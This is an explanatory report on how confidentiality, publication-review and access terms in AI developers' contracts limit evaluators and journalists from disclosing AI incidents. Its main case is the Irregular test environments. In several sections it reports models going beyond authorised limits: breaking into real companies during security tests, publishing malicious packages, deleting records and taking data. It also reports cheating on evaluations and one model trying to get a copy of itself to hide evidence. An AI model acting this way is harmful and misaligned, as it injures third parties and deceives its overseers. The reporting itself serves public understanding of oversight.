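# Contract terms that restrict evaluators and journalists from disclosing AI incidents

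## Who outside an AI company learns of an incident, and which contracts bind them

Companies that train and release AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, rely on many outsiders. Specialist firms test their models before release, cloud providers rent them computers, contractors supply software and labour, and news publishers license articles to them. Much of this work is done under contracts that require the outsider to keep the company's information confidential. An outsider may learn that a model has done something harmful or unauthorised long before the public does, but may have agreed not to disclose it.

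### Incidents, findings and vulnerabilities

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits, including during a test. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions many regulators consult, uses a narrower definition. Its *Name it to tame it* defines an incident as an event that leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and calls an event with only the potential for harm a "hazard". A model that escaped a test environment without affecting anything would probably be a hazard under that definition. The OECD's public monitor of incidents and hazards lists cases in which models accessed outside systems during security tests, under the heading *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026). Software generated that entry, and the OECD does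 not present it as an official view.

An evaluation finding is a result of testing or review that bears on a model's safety, whether or not any incident occurred. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks at a higher detected rate than any public model it had run on the same setup. METR made this finding through its own measurement. The same report refers to incidents inside OpenAI, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR knew of these incidents only because OpenAI chose to share them.

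A security vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could exploit. It may sit unused for years, and an incident can happen without one, for instance because somebody left a test environment connected to the internet. Security professionals have established practices for handling vulnerabilities, including a shared public catalogue called CVE, but AI incidents have no equivalent. In IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, Jack Nelson, the security chief of the software company Ivanti, suggested the CVE practice as an imperfect model. The article also cites Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security, which counted 59 publicly reported cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, took harmful actions their operators did not intend. The median time from the first action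 to disclosure was 70 days, and companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of cases. The count excludes incidents that never became public, so it cannot show how often companies stay silent.

### Who knows, and under what contract

Outside evaluators are the firms, nonprofits and public institutes that test a developer's models or review its safety practices. They may be the first to learn of an incident because it can happen during a test they are running. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two external testing partners had identified incidents in which model activity went beyond a test's boundaries. Irregular, a testing company, was working for several developers when models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI compromised outside organisations, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

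An evaluator usually has a services or research agreement that includes or comes with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). OpenAI requires its third-party assessors to sign an NDA and offers all of them payment, as it explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), though some decline the payment. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, but developers give it access to models and tokens, the units they use to meter usage.

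Contractors and cloud providers can come across an incident in their logs or in unusual traffic. Their agreements with a developer are likely to resemble other technology contracts. Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026) lists incident reporting, audit rights and termination rights among the terms routinely negotiated in software and outsourcing deals. These incident reports normally go from one party to the other, not to the public. Even a business that uses another company's model may depend on its contract to find out what went wrong. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) advises company lawyers that an investigation can depend on contractual rights to technical records.

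An affected organisation, meaning a company or public body whose systems an incident reached, often has no contract with the developer and so owes it no duty of confidentiality. If the organisation is also a customer or supplier of the developer, an existing confidentiality clause may cover what it learns. An affected organisation may also not know that the incident happened. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that after Anthropic's models broke out of tests into real systems, two of the affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the activity before they were told.

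Journalists normally have no contract with the companies they report on, but companies sometimes ask them to sign an NDA in return for a "sneak preview" of unreleased products or figures. *Non-disclosure agreements*, a guide from the Northern Irish business-advice service nibusinessinfo, describes this use as ordinary. A journalist's employer may also have a commercial deal with a developer. Independent researchers can also bring incidents to light. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and disclosed it only after independent researchers had revealed it.

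### Telling the public, and telling anyone else

A developer that has "disclosed" an incident may have told only one audience, such as a government, without informing the public. Under SB 53, California's law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, the state's Office of Emergency Services must set up a channel through which a developer or any member of the public can report a "critical safety incident". The California Legislature exempted those reports from the state's Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain them through an ordinary records request. The choice of audience can also affect whether the law protects the person who speaks. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, notes that California law generally protects employees who take a concern to the government, law enforcement or their own company, but not those who tell private third parties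 or the press.

Once notified, an affected organisation can immediately look for damage and block the route used to gain access. By early October 2026 OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity", Nolan reports. Private warnings of this sort may properly come before publication. Nelson told IT Brew that customer safety should decide the order, and that this may often mean contacting the software's users first. That argument supports delaying publication only until the people at risk have been warned.

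The last group is other developers, who may use the same evaluator or test environment and so face the same fault. They are the most awkward group to inform because they are also competitors. People familiar with Anthropic's and OpenAI's negotiations with evaluators told Reuters that the two companies fear evaluators' staff could carry proprietary information to rivals (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) raises a milder concern, that an evaluator who reviews several companies may pass on know-how unintentionally. A confidentiality clause written to prevent such leaks will also stop an evaluator from warning other developers, unless it includes an exception.

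### What evidence exists about the contracts

Most contracts between developers and these outsiders are unpublished, and they often make their own terms confidential. In the excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025, for example, confidential information includes "the terms and conditions of this Agreement". Such releases are rare, and this one is limited because OpenAI chose the excerpts and calls them illustrative.

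Other evidence is indirect. Evaluators sometimes describe their own terms. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces a statement in which Apollo Research describes its November 2026 agreement with OpenAI. A party's summary is better evidence of what that party believes it agreed to than of the contract's wording. Reporters occasionally see a document or speak to people in a negotiation, usually on condition of anonymity. Lawsuits can also force documents to be made public. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over what its attorney general counts as 80 incidents, but the claims it describes concern the incidents, not evaluators' contracts. Finally, one can infer from standard forms what an ordinary agreement probably contains.

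### How an NDA works

An NDA is a contract or clause in which a party promises not to reveal information defined as confidential. Common Paper's *Mutual Non-Disclosure Agreement*, a free template for general business use, contains the usual parts.

Most of the other terms depend on how the contract defines confidential information. Common Paper's form covers information that one party discloses or makes available, if that party labels it confidential or the recipient should reasonably understand that it is. The definition in OpenAI's excerpts is broader and includes whatever an evaluator learns about OpenAI during the work, the evaluator's own work product, and the outputs of models that OpenAI has not released. Under that wording, an evaluator's discovery can be OpenAI's confidential information as soon as the evaluator makes it.

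The agreement next states a permitted purpose, and the recipient may use the information only for that purpose. The recipient may share it only with staff and advisers who need it and who accept similar duties. The UK government's guide, also called *Non-disclosure agreements* (2015), advises the party with the secrets to state the purpose as precisely as possible, because that party can widen the purpose later but cannot narrow it.

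The duty of confidentiality has four standard exceptions: information that is already public through no fault of the recipient, that the recipient already held, that it rightfully received from someone else without restriction, or that it developed independently. Common Paper's form separately permits disclosure required by a law, regulator or court, provided the recipient gives the other side reasonable notice where the law allows.

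Confidentiality duties vary in length. The UK guide describes three or five years as common, and one of OpenAI's excerpts sets two. Trade secrets, roughly information whose value depends on secrecy, typically stay protected for as long as they qualify. Under Common Paper's terms, the recipient's duty of confidentiality continues after the contract ends.

If the recipient breaks the promise, the other party can sue for damages, though the nibusinessinfo guide warns that suing may be slow and expensive and the damages hard to quantify. The other party can also ask a court for an injunction, an order that forbids the disclosure before it happens. An injunction is the more serious risk for anyone who wants to publish safety information promptly, because even a temporary order can last until a warning would no longer help.

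### A hypothetical case

Suppose a developer hires an evaluator to measure how well an unreleased model can hack. The test is supposed to involve only dummy machines, but the evaluator later reads the logs and finds that the model entered the systems of an uninvolved company. The evaluator tells the developer. Weeks later, the developer still hasn't told the affected company, any authority or the public.

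If the two had signed only Common Paper's form, the evaluator might argue that the client never "disclosed" the break-in, because the evaluator observed it for itself. The client would reply that by making the model available, it also made the model's behaviour available. Either argument might succeed. The evaluator could hardly make its argument under OpenAI's wording, which expressly makes outputs of unreleased models confidential.

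The exceptions do not help the evaluator much. The break-in is not public, and the evaluator learned of it during the job, by using the client's model. If the uninvolved company found the intrusion and told the evaluator about it without restriction, the evaluator could repeat that account, but the company may have noticed nothing. The exception for legal compulsion requires a law or an order that compels disclosure, so it does not cover a voluntary tip to an agency. Common Paper's form has no exception for public safety. On the text alone, then, the evaluator needs its client's written approval even to warn the victim. Whether a court would enforce the promise in such circumstances is a separate legal question.

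### Four ways a contract reduces disclosure

The hypothetical case depends on a clause that forbids speech. Such clauses exist in the industry. Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing a developer's confidential information without consent. These clauses also have a real justification. METR considers it valuable that developers can share technical details in confidence, and OpenAI might never have told METR about the incidents inside the company without some such promise.

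A contract may instead let the evaluator publish but give the developer publication review, a right to see, correct, redact or approve the report before it appears. OpenAI's communications and legal teams reviewed and approved METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it states that it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone as a result of the review. The contract gave OpenAI more power than that understanding suggested. METR says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

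Access terms take effect earlier, by limiting what an evaluator can learn. They fix which models, records, people and dates an evaluator may examine, and for how long. An investigator who never receives the relevant logs can't disclose what they contain. Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time; two of them, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have reasons for limits, including the risk of leaks and the staff hours that supervision takes, but the effect on public knowledge is the same whatever the reason.

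Finally, a contract can leave outsiders free to speak but still discourage them from doing so, because the developer can end the relationship. An evaluator may lawfully publish a damaging result that no confidentiality clause covers, perhaps one drawn entirely from a released model, but the developer may then lawfully decline to work with it again. Many contracts allow termination for convenience, which requires no showing of fault, and Common Paper's form lets either side end the agreement "for any or no reason" on written notice. An evaluator cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's permission, so losing one client may close off a large part of its field. The evaluator can foresee this before it writes anything, so the developer does not need to threaten it. No court will review what happened, since nobody has broken a contract.

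Unpaid evaluators can face this pressure too. METR takes no payment for its assessments but still needs access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone tells them so. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, wrote a report on the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They have said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stand by their findings, and Reuters reports no threat from OpenAI. They were concerned about future investigations at any developer, so even an evaluator that doesn't mind losing a particular client may soften a report.

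A developer that drops a critical evaluator risks looking to outsiders as if it had something to hide. That risk is much smaller if the engagement was confidential and outsiders didn't know about it.

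## Confidentiality clauses and the evaluator that served four developers

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish standard terms for companies that supply them with services. The terms cover many kinds of contractors and may not apply to evaluators, since an evaluator may have negotiated its own agreement. They are still a fair guide to what the two developers ask of outsiders by default.

### What suppliers promise Anthropic and OpenAI

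Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) applies to any contractor named in a statement of work, a document that describes the particular job. Its basic definition of confidential information is close to the one in Common Paper's template. But the agreement also makes everything the contractor delivers Anthropic's confidential information, along with any "Developed IP", which means anything protectable that either side creates or discovers in connection with the agreement. An evaluator's report on a model would probably be a deliverable, so Anthropic would own it and the evaluator would have to keep its own findings confidential.

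The contractor keeps its "Background IP", which is whatever it owned before the job or built independently of it. An evaluator that brings its own test environment can therefore disclose some information, because a company can normally reveal its own confidential information.

The definition has three of the four standard exceptions but lacks the one for information the recipient already held. Like Common Paper's form, the agreement permits disclosure when the law compels it, but the contractor must also cooperate if Anthropic tries to resist the order. No exception lets a contractor voluntarily warn the public, an affected organisation or a regulator.

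Neither Anthropic nor the contractor may make a public statement about the agreement without the other's written approval, and the contractor may not use Anthropic's name for marketing. A contractor that discovers a "security incident" must email Anthropic within 48 hours, even if it doesn't yet know how serious the incident is. Anthropic left that term undefined, but the email must describe the personal data or confidential information affected, so the drafters probably had leaks in mind and not a model that attacks a third party.

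The agreement caps most claims at what Anthropic pays the contractor, but the cap does not apply to a breach of confidentiality. Anthropic could also end the agreement immediately over such a breach, without the 30 days allowed for fixing other breaches. The duty of confidentiality continues after the agreement ends, and the clause sets no end date. An evaluator that wants a right to warn the public would have to negotiate a term in the statement of work that expressly replaces the standard clause.

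OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) form part of a longer supplier agreement, and many of them concern contractors who work for OpenAI's own customers. The measures define "Confidential Data" as everything the supplier obtains from OpenAI or its customers, or produces for them, while doing the job. This expressly includes contractual, billing and staffing information, so the terms of the relationship are confidential too. The definition has no exceptions, although the main agreement may contain some.

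OpenAI's rule on security incidents is stricter than Anthropic's. The supplier must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. If the incident involves confidential data, or OpenAI's or a customer's systems, the supplier must not tell any customer, regulator or other third party unless OpenAI directs it to or the law requires it. OpenAI controls the "timing, content, and manner" of any notice that the law leaves open. This makes sense in an ordinary data breach, because the company that holds the customer relationship often has the legal duty to notify, and a supplier's hasty message could contradict that company's notice.

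The rule fits less well when a model breaks into the website of an unconnected company. OpenAI defines a security incident as one affecting customer data, confidential data, OpenAI's or customers' systems, or systems used for the services, and that website is none of these. An evaluator under these terms could therefore argue that the ban on notifying third parties doesn't apply. But it would know of the break-in from logs generated during the job, which are Confidential Data. The measures allow a supplier to use such data only to provide the services, so a voluntary warning would still carry a legal risk. Like Anthropic's agreement, OpenAI's measures contain no exception for public safety.

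OpenAI also bars people assigned to its work from simultaneously providing similar services to another AI lab unless it approves in writing. Reuters reports that a comparable restriction is under discussion for embedded evaluators, who would be employed by an evaluator but work inside a developer. Such a rule makes leaks between competitors less likely, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice that two developers have the same problem.

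### Reasons for secrecy

Developers let evaluators use models months before release, and an evaluator may learn what a model can do, when it will come out and how the developer built it. A rival could use all of this, so developers would probably share less without a promise of confidentiality.

Evaluators have their own reasons to keep test content private. If the tasks and answers become public, later models may learn them in training, and a good score will no longer prove ability. A detailed account of a successful attack in a cyber test can also be dangerous, because readers could use parts of it as instructions.

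Affected organisations need protection too. In the 2026 incidents, the evaluator Irregular found that one real website its tests had reached lacked several common security practices, and that most advanced models could easily exploit it. Naming the website before its owner had fixed it would have invited more attacks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) promised the release of one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others to protect the organisations concerned.

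These are strong reasons for withholding names, transcripts and test tasks, sometimes for a long time, but much weaker reasons for hiding that an incident happened. Anthropic published its account six days after identifying the three incidents, without naming the organisations. One of the models was unreleased, and Anthropic called it an internal research test model.

### How METR keeps its clients apart

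An evaluator can keep more information confidential than its contracts require. METR, whose assessments of OpenAI's models appear above, published a description of its confidentiality policy, which it dates to February 2026. Under the policy, METR sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed", and puts the level in the names of documents and chat channels. The policy covers METR's relationships with developers and its funding as well as technical secrets.

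The most restricted level of information includes what an unreleased model can do, when METR will test it and which developer made it. Only the researchers directly involved may know these things or see the model's outputs. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows who developed it. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

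METR's list of possible slips includes confirming that it does *not* have access to something. If a reporter asks about four developers, and an evaluator denies working with three of them but declines to comment on the fourth, the reporter learns that the evaluator works with the fourth. A careful evaluator therefore has to decline all four questions, including those it could otherwise answer harmlessly.

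METR also tells its staff not to comment on developers on the basis of non-public information. They may cite a specific result, for example that one developer's model did better than another's on METR's tasks. Except in official communication, they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no developer has anything close to a given capability. The policy makes sense for an organisation that several rivals trust with their secrets, but it means that the people best placed to compare developers must be especially careful about doing so in public.

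These are METR's own rules, and METR can change them without asking a client. Separation within an evaluator can also be partial. METR lets staff share tasks and infrastructure more freely than model outputs, so a colleague outside an evaluation might still find a fault in the shared tasks or infrastructure.

### The test environments that were open to the internet

Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, is a security-testing company in Tel Aviv. According to ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and it raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million. Google also used it. Irregular builds simulated computer networks and measures how well a model can attack them. Developers normally want results within 48 to 72 hours, and a round of tests involves thousands of runs or more.

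The tests at issue were capture-the-flag exercises. The evaluator hides secret information, the "flag", on a simulated machine and instructs the model to break in and retrieve it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one scenario, which measured whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a company's database. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name. They usually check such names against real businesses and websites, but this time they missed a little-known domain with the same name.

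The instructions gave the addresses of the simulated target, and in the vast majority of runs the model stayed inside the simulation. In a handful, it went to the real domain instead. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. The models could reach the real domain because the test environment was connected to the internet, although according to their prompts they had no access. The break-ins were hard to spot because they usually came hundreds of steps into a run, among logs full of attacks that were part of the exercise.

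Anthropic found three incidents when it searched 141,006 test runs. In four of those runs, its Claude Opus 4.7 model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it stopped.

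OpenAI's model also exploited a website that shared a name with the fictional target, then operated the site using credentials it had found. Meta said that one of its models had connected to the internet and compromised another organisation's systems, according to a briefing by CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two.

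The details of the cause are disputed. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew the machines had live internet access. Irregular calls the access unintentional. But a person familiar with the matter told Sabin that evaluations of this kind typically have internet access, and that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, later blamed human error and time pressure but has disclosed few technical details.

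### Who told whom, and when

The sequence apparently began at Anthropic. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an incident that did not involve Irregular. On 23 July Anthropic began searching its own test transcripts and stopped its cyber evaluations. It identified the three incidents the next day. On 27 July it told Irregular and two of the three affected organisations, but could not immediately reach the third.

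Irregular then passed the warning on. OpenAI states that Irregular notified it on 29 July. Google was told at the end of July, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). No exact date is available for Meta, but Irregular told Sabin in September that all "relevant labs were notified in late July".

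| Developer | How it learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own search found three incidents on 24 July and a fourth in August | 30 July; 9 September for the fourth |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Irregular told it in late July, by Irregular's account | About 5 August |
| Google | Irregular told it at the end of July | 18 September |

Irregular describes the discovery slightly differently. It says it identified the problem "as part of our review" and acted after working with one of its customers. Both accounts can be true if Irregular's review began after Anthropic called, but only Anthropic gives dates. It is also unclear whether anyone noticed a warning sign earlier. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained in a letter to Anthropic on 2 September that the company had not answered this question. He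 asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unexpected network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the logs.

Accounts of who warned the affected organisations also overlap. Anthropic and Google each say they contacted the organisations their models had reached. Irregular says it "ensured that the affected parties were notified", which could mean that it sent the notices itself or checked that its clients had. Different developers' models targeted the same domain, so its owner may have heard from several companies. Google also informed federal authorities, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. So at some point before mid-September, the authorities and at least three outside companies knew about the Gemini break-ins but the public did not.

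In the first week of August, Irregular acknowledged that the Meta incident had the same cause as Anthropic's, but it was reluctant to discuss its other clients. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that The Record, a cybersecurity news site, asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only clients affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was ongoing and that they could not "go into further details". The spokesperson added that there were "no current open issues", but would not say whether "issues" meant faults in the test environment or undisclosed incidents. Irregular later said it had notified Google the week before the article appeared on 7 August.

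A week later, on Friday 14 August, Irregular published its own post. It wrote that it had timed the report "to follow public comments from all relevant customers", out of respect for their processes, but Google had made no public comment. Irregular may have meant only the customers who planned to comment, but an ordinary reader would have concluded that every affected customer had spoken. Elsewhere in the post, Irregular wrote, more accurately, that it had waited so that "some of the relevant parties" could complete their disclosures. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the post did not give the total number of incidents.

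Google confirmed the Gemini incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. It said it had not disclosed them earlier because they had caused no harm, and it compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays researchers to report flaws in its software. The comparison is weak, because a company that runs a bug bounty invites people to look for flaws, whereas these three companies did not know a test was under way. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, objected that models were exceeding their limits and carrying out real cyberattacks. Google's better argument is that it had told the affected companies and the authorities, so the people who could act on the information had it.

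In its post, Irregular attributed the four developers' disclosures to one underlying issue that "originated from a single evaluation scenario". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of three incidents in three different scenarios, only one of which involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Irregular's claim is more plausible if the common issue was the open internet connection, but a connection that affected several scenarios is a wider fault than a badly chosen name.

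The incidents also turned out to have begun earlier than was first known. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dated them to May, but Anthropic had already dated its earliest to April. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. All four took place in environments built by the same partner. Anthropic had missed a set of transcripts in its first search and noticed them only while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar or greater severity.

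### One fault, several clients

An evaluator that serves several developers may be the only organisation that can see a fault their models share. Each developer decides what to publish about its own model and may not know about faults in the others. If the evaluator does not disclose the fault, the public learns of it one developer at a time and may never learn how many models had it.

The public count of affected developers rose from one on 30 July to three in the first week of August and stayed there for about six weeks, although the true number was four. During those weeks, members of Congress wrote to Anthropic about its three incidents, and Casar asked the company to confirm that there were no others. They could not ask Google similar questions without knowing that it was also affected.

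The piecemeal disclosures also made the events harder to interpret, and many readers in August took them for separate breakouts. Constantin argues that four companies losing control of four models would be evidence of what the models can do, while one badly configured test environment is a supplier management problem. An early statement from Irregular covering all its clients would have corrected the misreading and might have helped the developers' reputations.

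But the common cause does not explain everything, because the models behaved differently once they reached the internet. Google says that Gemini stopped each time it became apparent that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs, even though it had written in its reasoning that the company was real. A full comparison would need the transcripts from all four developers, and Irregular, which ran the tests, may have been the only organisation able to make one.

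A developer's account of its own model can also change. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as its developer intends. It also wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the simulation. In September, after further experiments, it said that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model had written about itself, and that the models had read the evidence selectively and acted recklessly. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which the July post had not mentioned. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but its first account was incomplete even though it had the full transcripts and had worked with the evaluator. Google's statement that its model "acted appropriately" may be right, but it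 is also a developer's early judgement of its own product.

If an evaluator in Irregular's position had signed terms like those in Anthropic's published agreement, it could probably have described its own test environment to the public, since it would have built that independently. It might have announced that machines in a certain set of exercises had been open to the internet between certain dates, and urged anyone who had used them to check their records. It could not have said that Claude had broken into a company, because that fact came from running Anthropic's model. OpenAI's wording is more restrictive because it covers information that the supplier generates on OpenAI's behalf. That includes a log of the network settings during an OpenAI test, even if the log describes only the supplier's machines.

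Disclosing only the number of affected clients can still reveal who they are, because few developers make advanced models. Three had already come forward, and Sabin describes Google as one of the only AI labs that had not yet disclosed such a breach. If Irregular had announced in August that four clients were affected, reporters would have asked Google whether it was the fourth. METR warns its staff about this kind of identification by exclusion, which becomes easier with each developer that discloses.

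The contracts can also make it harder for an evaluator to privately warn one client about an incident at another. Anthropic's agreement prohibits a contractor from giving it any third party's confidential information unless both Anthropic and the third party consent in writing. The clause protects Anthropic from being accused of receiving a rival's secrets. Read literally, it would also stop an evaluator from telling Anthropic that another developer's model had just escaped through the same gap. The evaluator would need a way to describe the gap without describing the other client's test.

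Irregular evidently found a way to warn its clients. OpenAI heard within two days of Anthropic's call to Irregular, and Google within about four. Irregular could have told each developer about its own runs without revealing another client's secrets. OpenAI adds that Irregular "has also communicated about related incidents involving other labs", but it does not say to whom, and by then Anthropic's incidents were public. Sharing an evaluator helped the developers at this stage. If each had used a different company with a similar fault, the others would have learned of Anthropic's discovery only when Anthropic published it.

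Warnings like these depend on records. SC Media's commentary notes that testing contracts cover a particular engagement, while the fault may lie in equipment that the evaluator uses for many. It raises the question of whether an evaluator that finds a misconfiguration three months later could still tell a client which of its runs were affected. The published terms differ on how long records are kept. OpenAI's measures generally require suppliers to keep confidential data for seven years and to preserve evidence of a security incident. Anthropic's agreement requires a contractor to return and destroy Anthropic's material when the agreement ends. That protects an unreleased model from leaks, but it could leave a former evaluator unable to reconstruct what happened.

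### Whether a contract kept Irregular quiet

Irregular has given two reasons for saying little. On 7 August it cited the ongoing investigation, and a week later it cited respect for its customers' processes. It did not mention a contract either time. Its agreements with the four developers are unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether they required its silence.

Some of what the evaluator did fits a strict confidentiality clause. It discussed Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta after their incidents had become public, and it confirmed to Axios that Gemini was involved only after Google had done so. It refused to say how many clients were affected. The evaluation contract that Reuters saw contains a promise to keep the client's information secret.

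The same conduct has other explanations. Irregular depends on a handful of large customers and would hardly want to embarrass one of them, even if its contract allowed it. It also had legal reasons to be careful, since its test environments were involved in what may have been computer crimes. Martin asked Irregular and the three developers whether they had heard from the police or faced legal action, and none responded. The investigation was also genuine, and any firm total given in early August might well have needed correcting, since Anthropic's first search had missed an incident.

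An unfinished investigation is a good reason to withhold a final total, but not to refuse to say whether any other client was affected, if Irregular had already told Google that it was. By 7 August the answer to The Record's question was yes, and further findings could not have changed that. Irregular must therefore have had another reason for not answering. Most likely, it regarded the Gemini incidents as Google's to disclose, as its remark about customers' processes also suggests. It could have held that view because of a confidentiality clause or out of professional habit.

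A clause like the one in Anthropic's supplier terms would have been enough to prevent Irregular from naming Google, but it is unknown whether one did. The contract would settle this, as would evidence that Irregular asked Google for permission to speak and Google refused.

Such a clause is not needed to explain Google's own silence. Google was free to publish at any time after the end of July, and it said it chose not to because it saw no harm to report. If Irregular's contract did forbid Irregular to speak, Google alone decided whether to disclose the incident until a newspaper asked.

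## Who controls what an evaluator publishes

Irregular said little about its clients' incidents, but it publishes some of its work for them. OpenAI lists Irregular's assessment of GPT-5 among the outside reports published after OpenAI reviewed them, along with METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's report on o1, an earlier model. Readers can't tell from the word "reviewed" whether a developer had the right to stop publication or only to point out errors such as a wrong date.

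### Five degrees of publication review

| Degree | What the developer may do | What a reader may conclude from a published report |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Read the text shortly before it appears and comment on it | The evaluator chose the words and the omissions |
| Correction of facts | Point out errors, which the evaluator has agreed to fix | The developer had a chance to dispute the facts, and the judgements are the evaluator's |
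| Redaction | Remove non-public information | The remaining text is the evaluator's, but evidence may be missing, and so may any conclusion that would reveal it |
| Approval of the whole text | Withhold consent until it accepts the wording | The developer was willing to let every sentence appear |
| Veto | Stop publication altogether | The developer decided not to block this report, but it may have blocked others |

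Approval and veto rights are similar in practice. A developer with only a veto can in theory just accept or reject the text, but it can always tell the evaluator which changes would persuade it not to object. The boundary between facts and judgements is also uncertain. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol "cheated" on its tasks, and published a definition of cheating to support the word. A developer with a right to correct facts might claim that the word is an error when the evaluator considers it a finding, so the contract needs to specify who decides.

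If a contract lets a developer correct facts in a report but sets no deadline for its reply, the developer can delay publication for months. When the report warns about a model already in use, that delay could do as much damage as a veto.

Criticism in a published report is informative under all five arrangements, because the developer had no reason to add it. If the developer could have removed criticism, its absence is much weaker evidence.

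### OpenAI's right to approve

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 with some redactions. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed them in a comment on the forum LessWrong. METR had removed details of a checklist of assurances that it uses in its assessments, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

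OpenAI's formal power was probably much wider than those redactions suggest. In November 2025 it said that it reviews and approves outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, citing the GPT-5 report as an example. One of the contract excerpts it released at the same time requires an evaluator to submit its work for "review and approval in writing" before any publication. The excerpt does not limit OpenAI's grounds for refusal or set a deadline for its answer.

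METR described the same power that November in its report on another model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In a note on independence, METR wrote that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval of this post". Its note on GPT-5.6 Sol contains the same sentence. Both times, METR described an informal understanding that OpenAI would look only for confidential material. OpenAI's own account of the review is slightly broader and includes factual accuracy. It is also a little surprising that a communications team was involved if OpenAI only wanted to protect secrets, though the team might just have been coordinating the launch.

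On the scale above, these reports belong under approval of the whole text, although METR says OpenAI used its power only to redact. OpenAI deserves some credit for letting METR tell readers that OpenAI could have blocked certain conclusions. But the notes on independence were part of the posts OpenAI approved, so readers have to rely on a statement OpenAI cleared to judge whether it interfered.

METR adds that it may freely publish anything that depended only on access that has since become public. For example, the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report gives METR's measurement of the model's "time horizon" as about 2 hours 40 minutes, meaning that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled humans that long. Once the model was on sale, METR could publish this kind of result without asking anyone.

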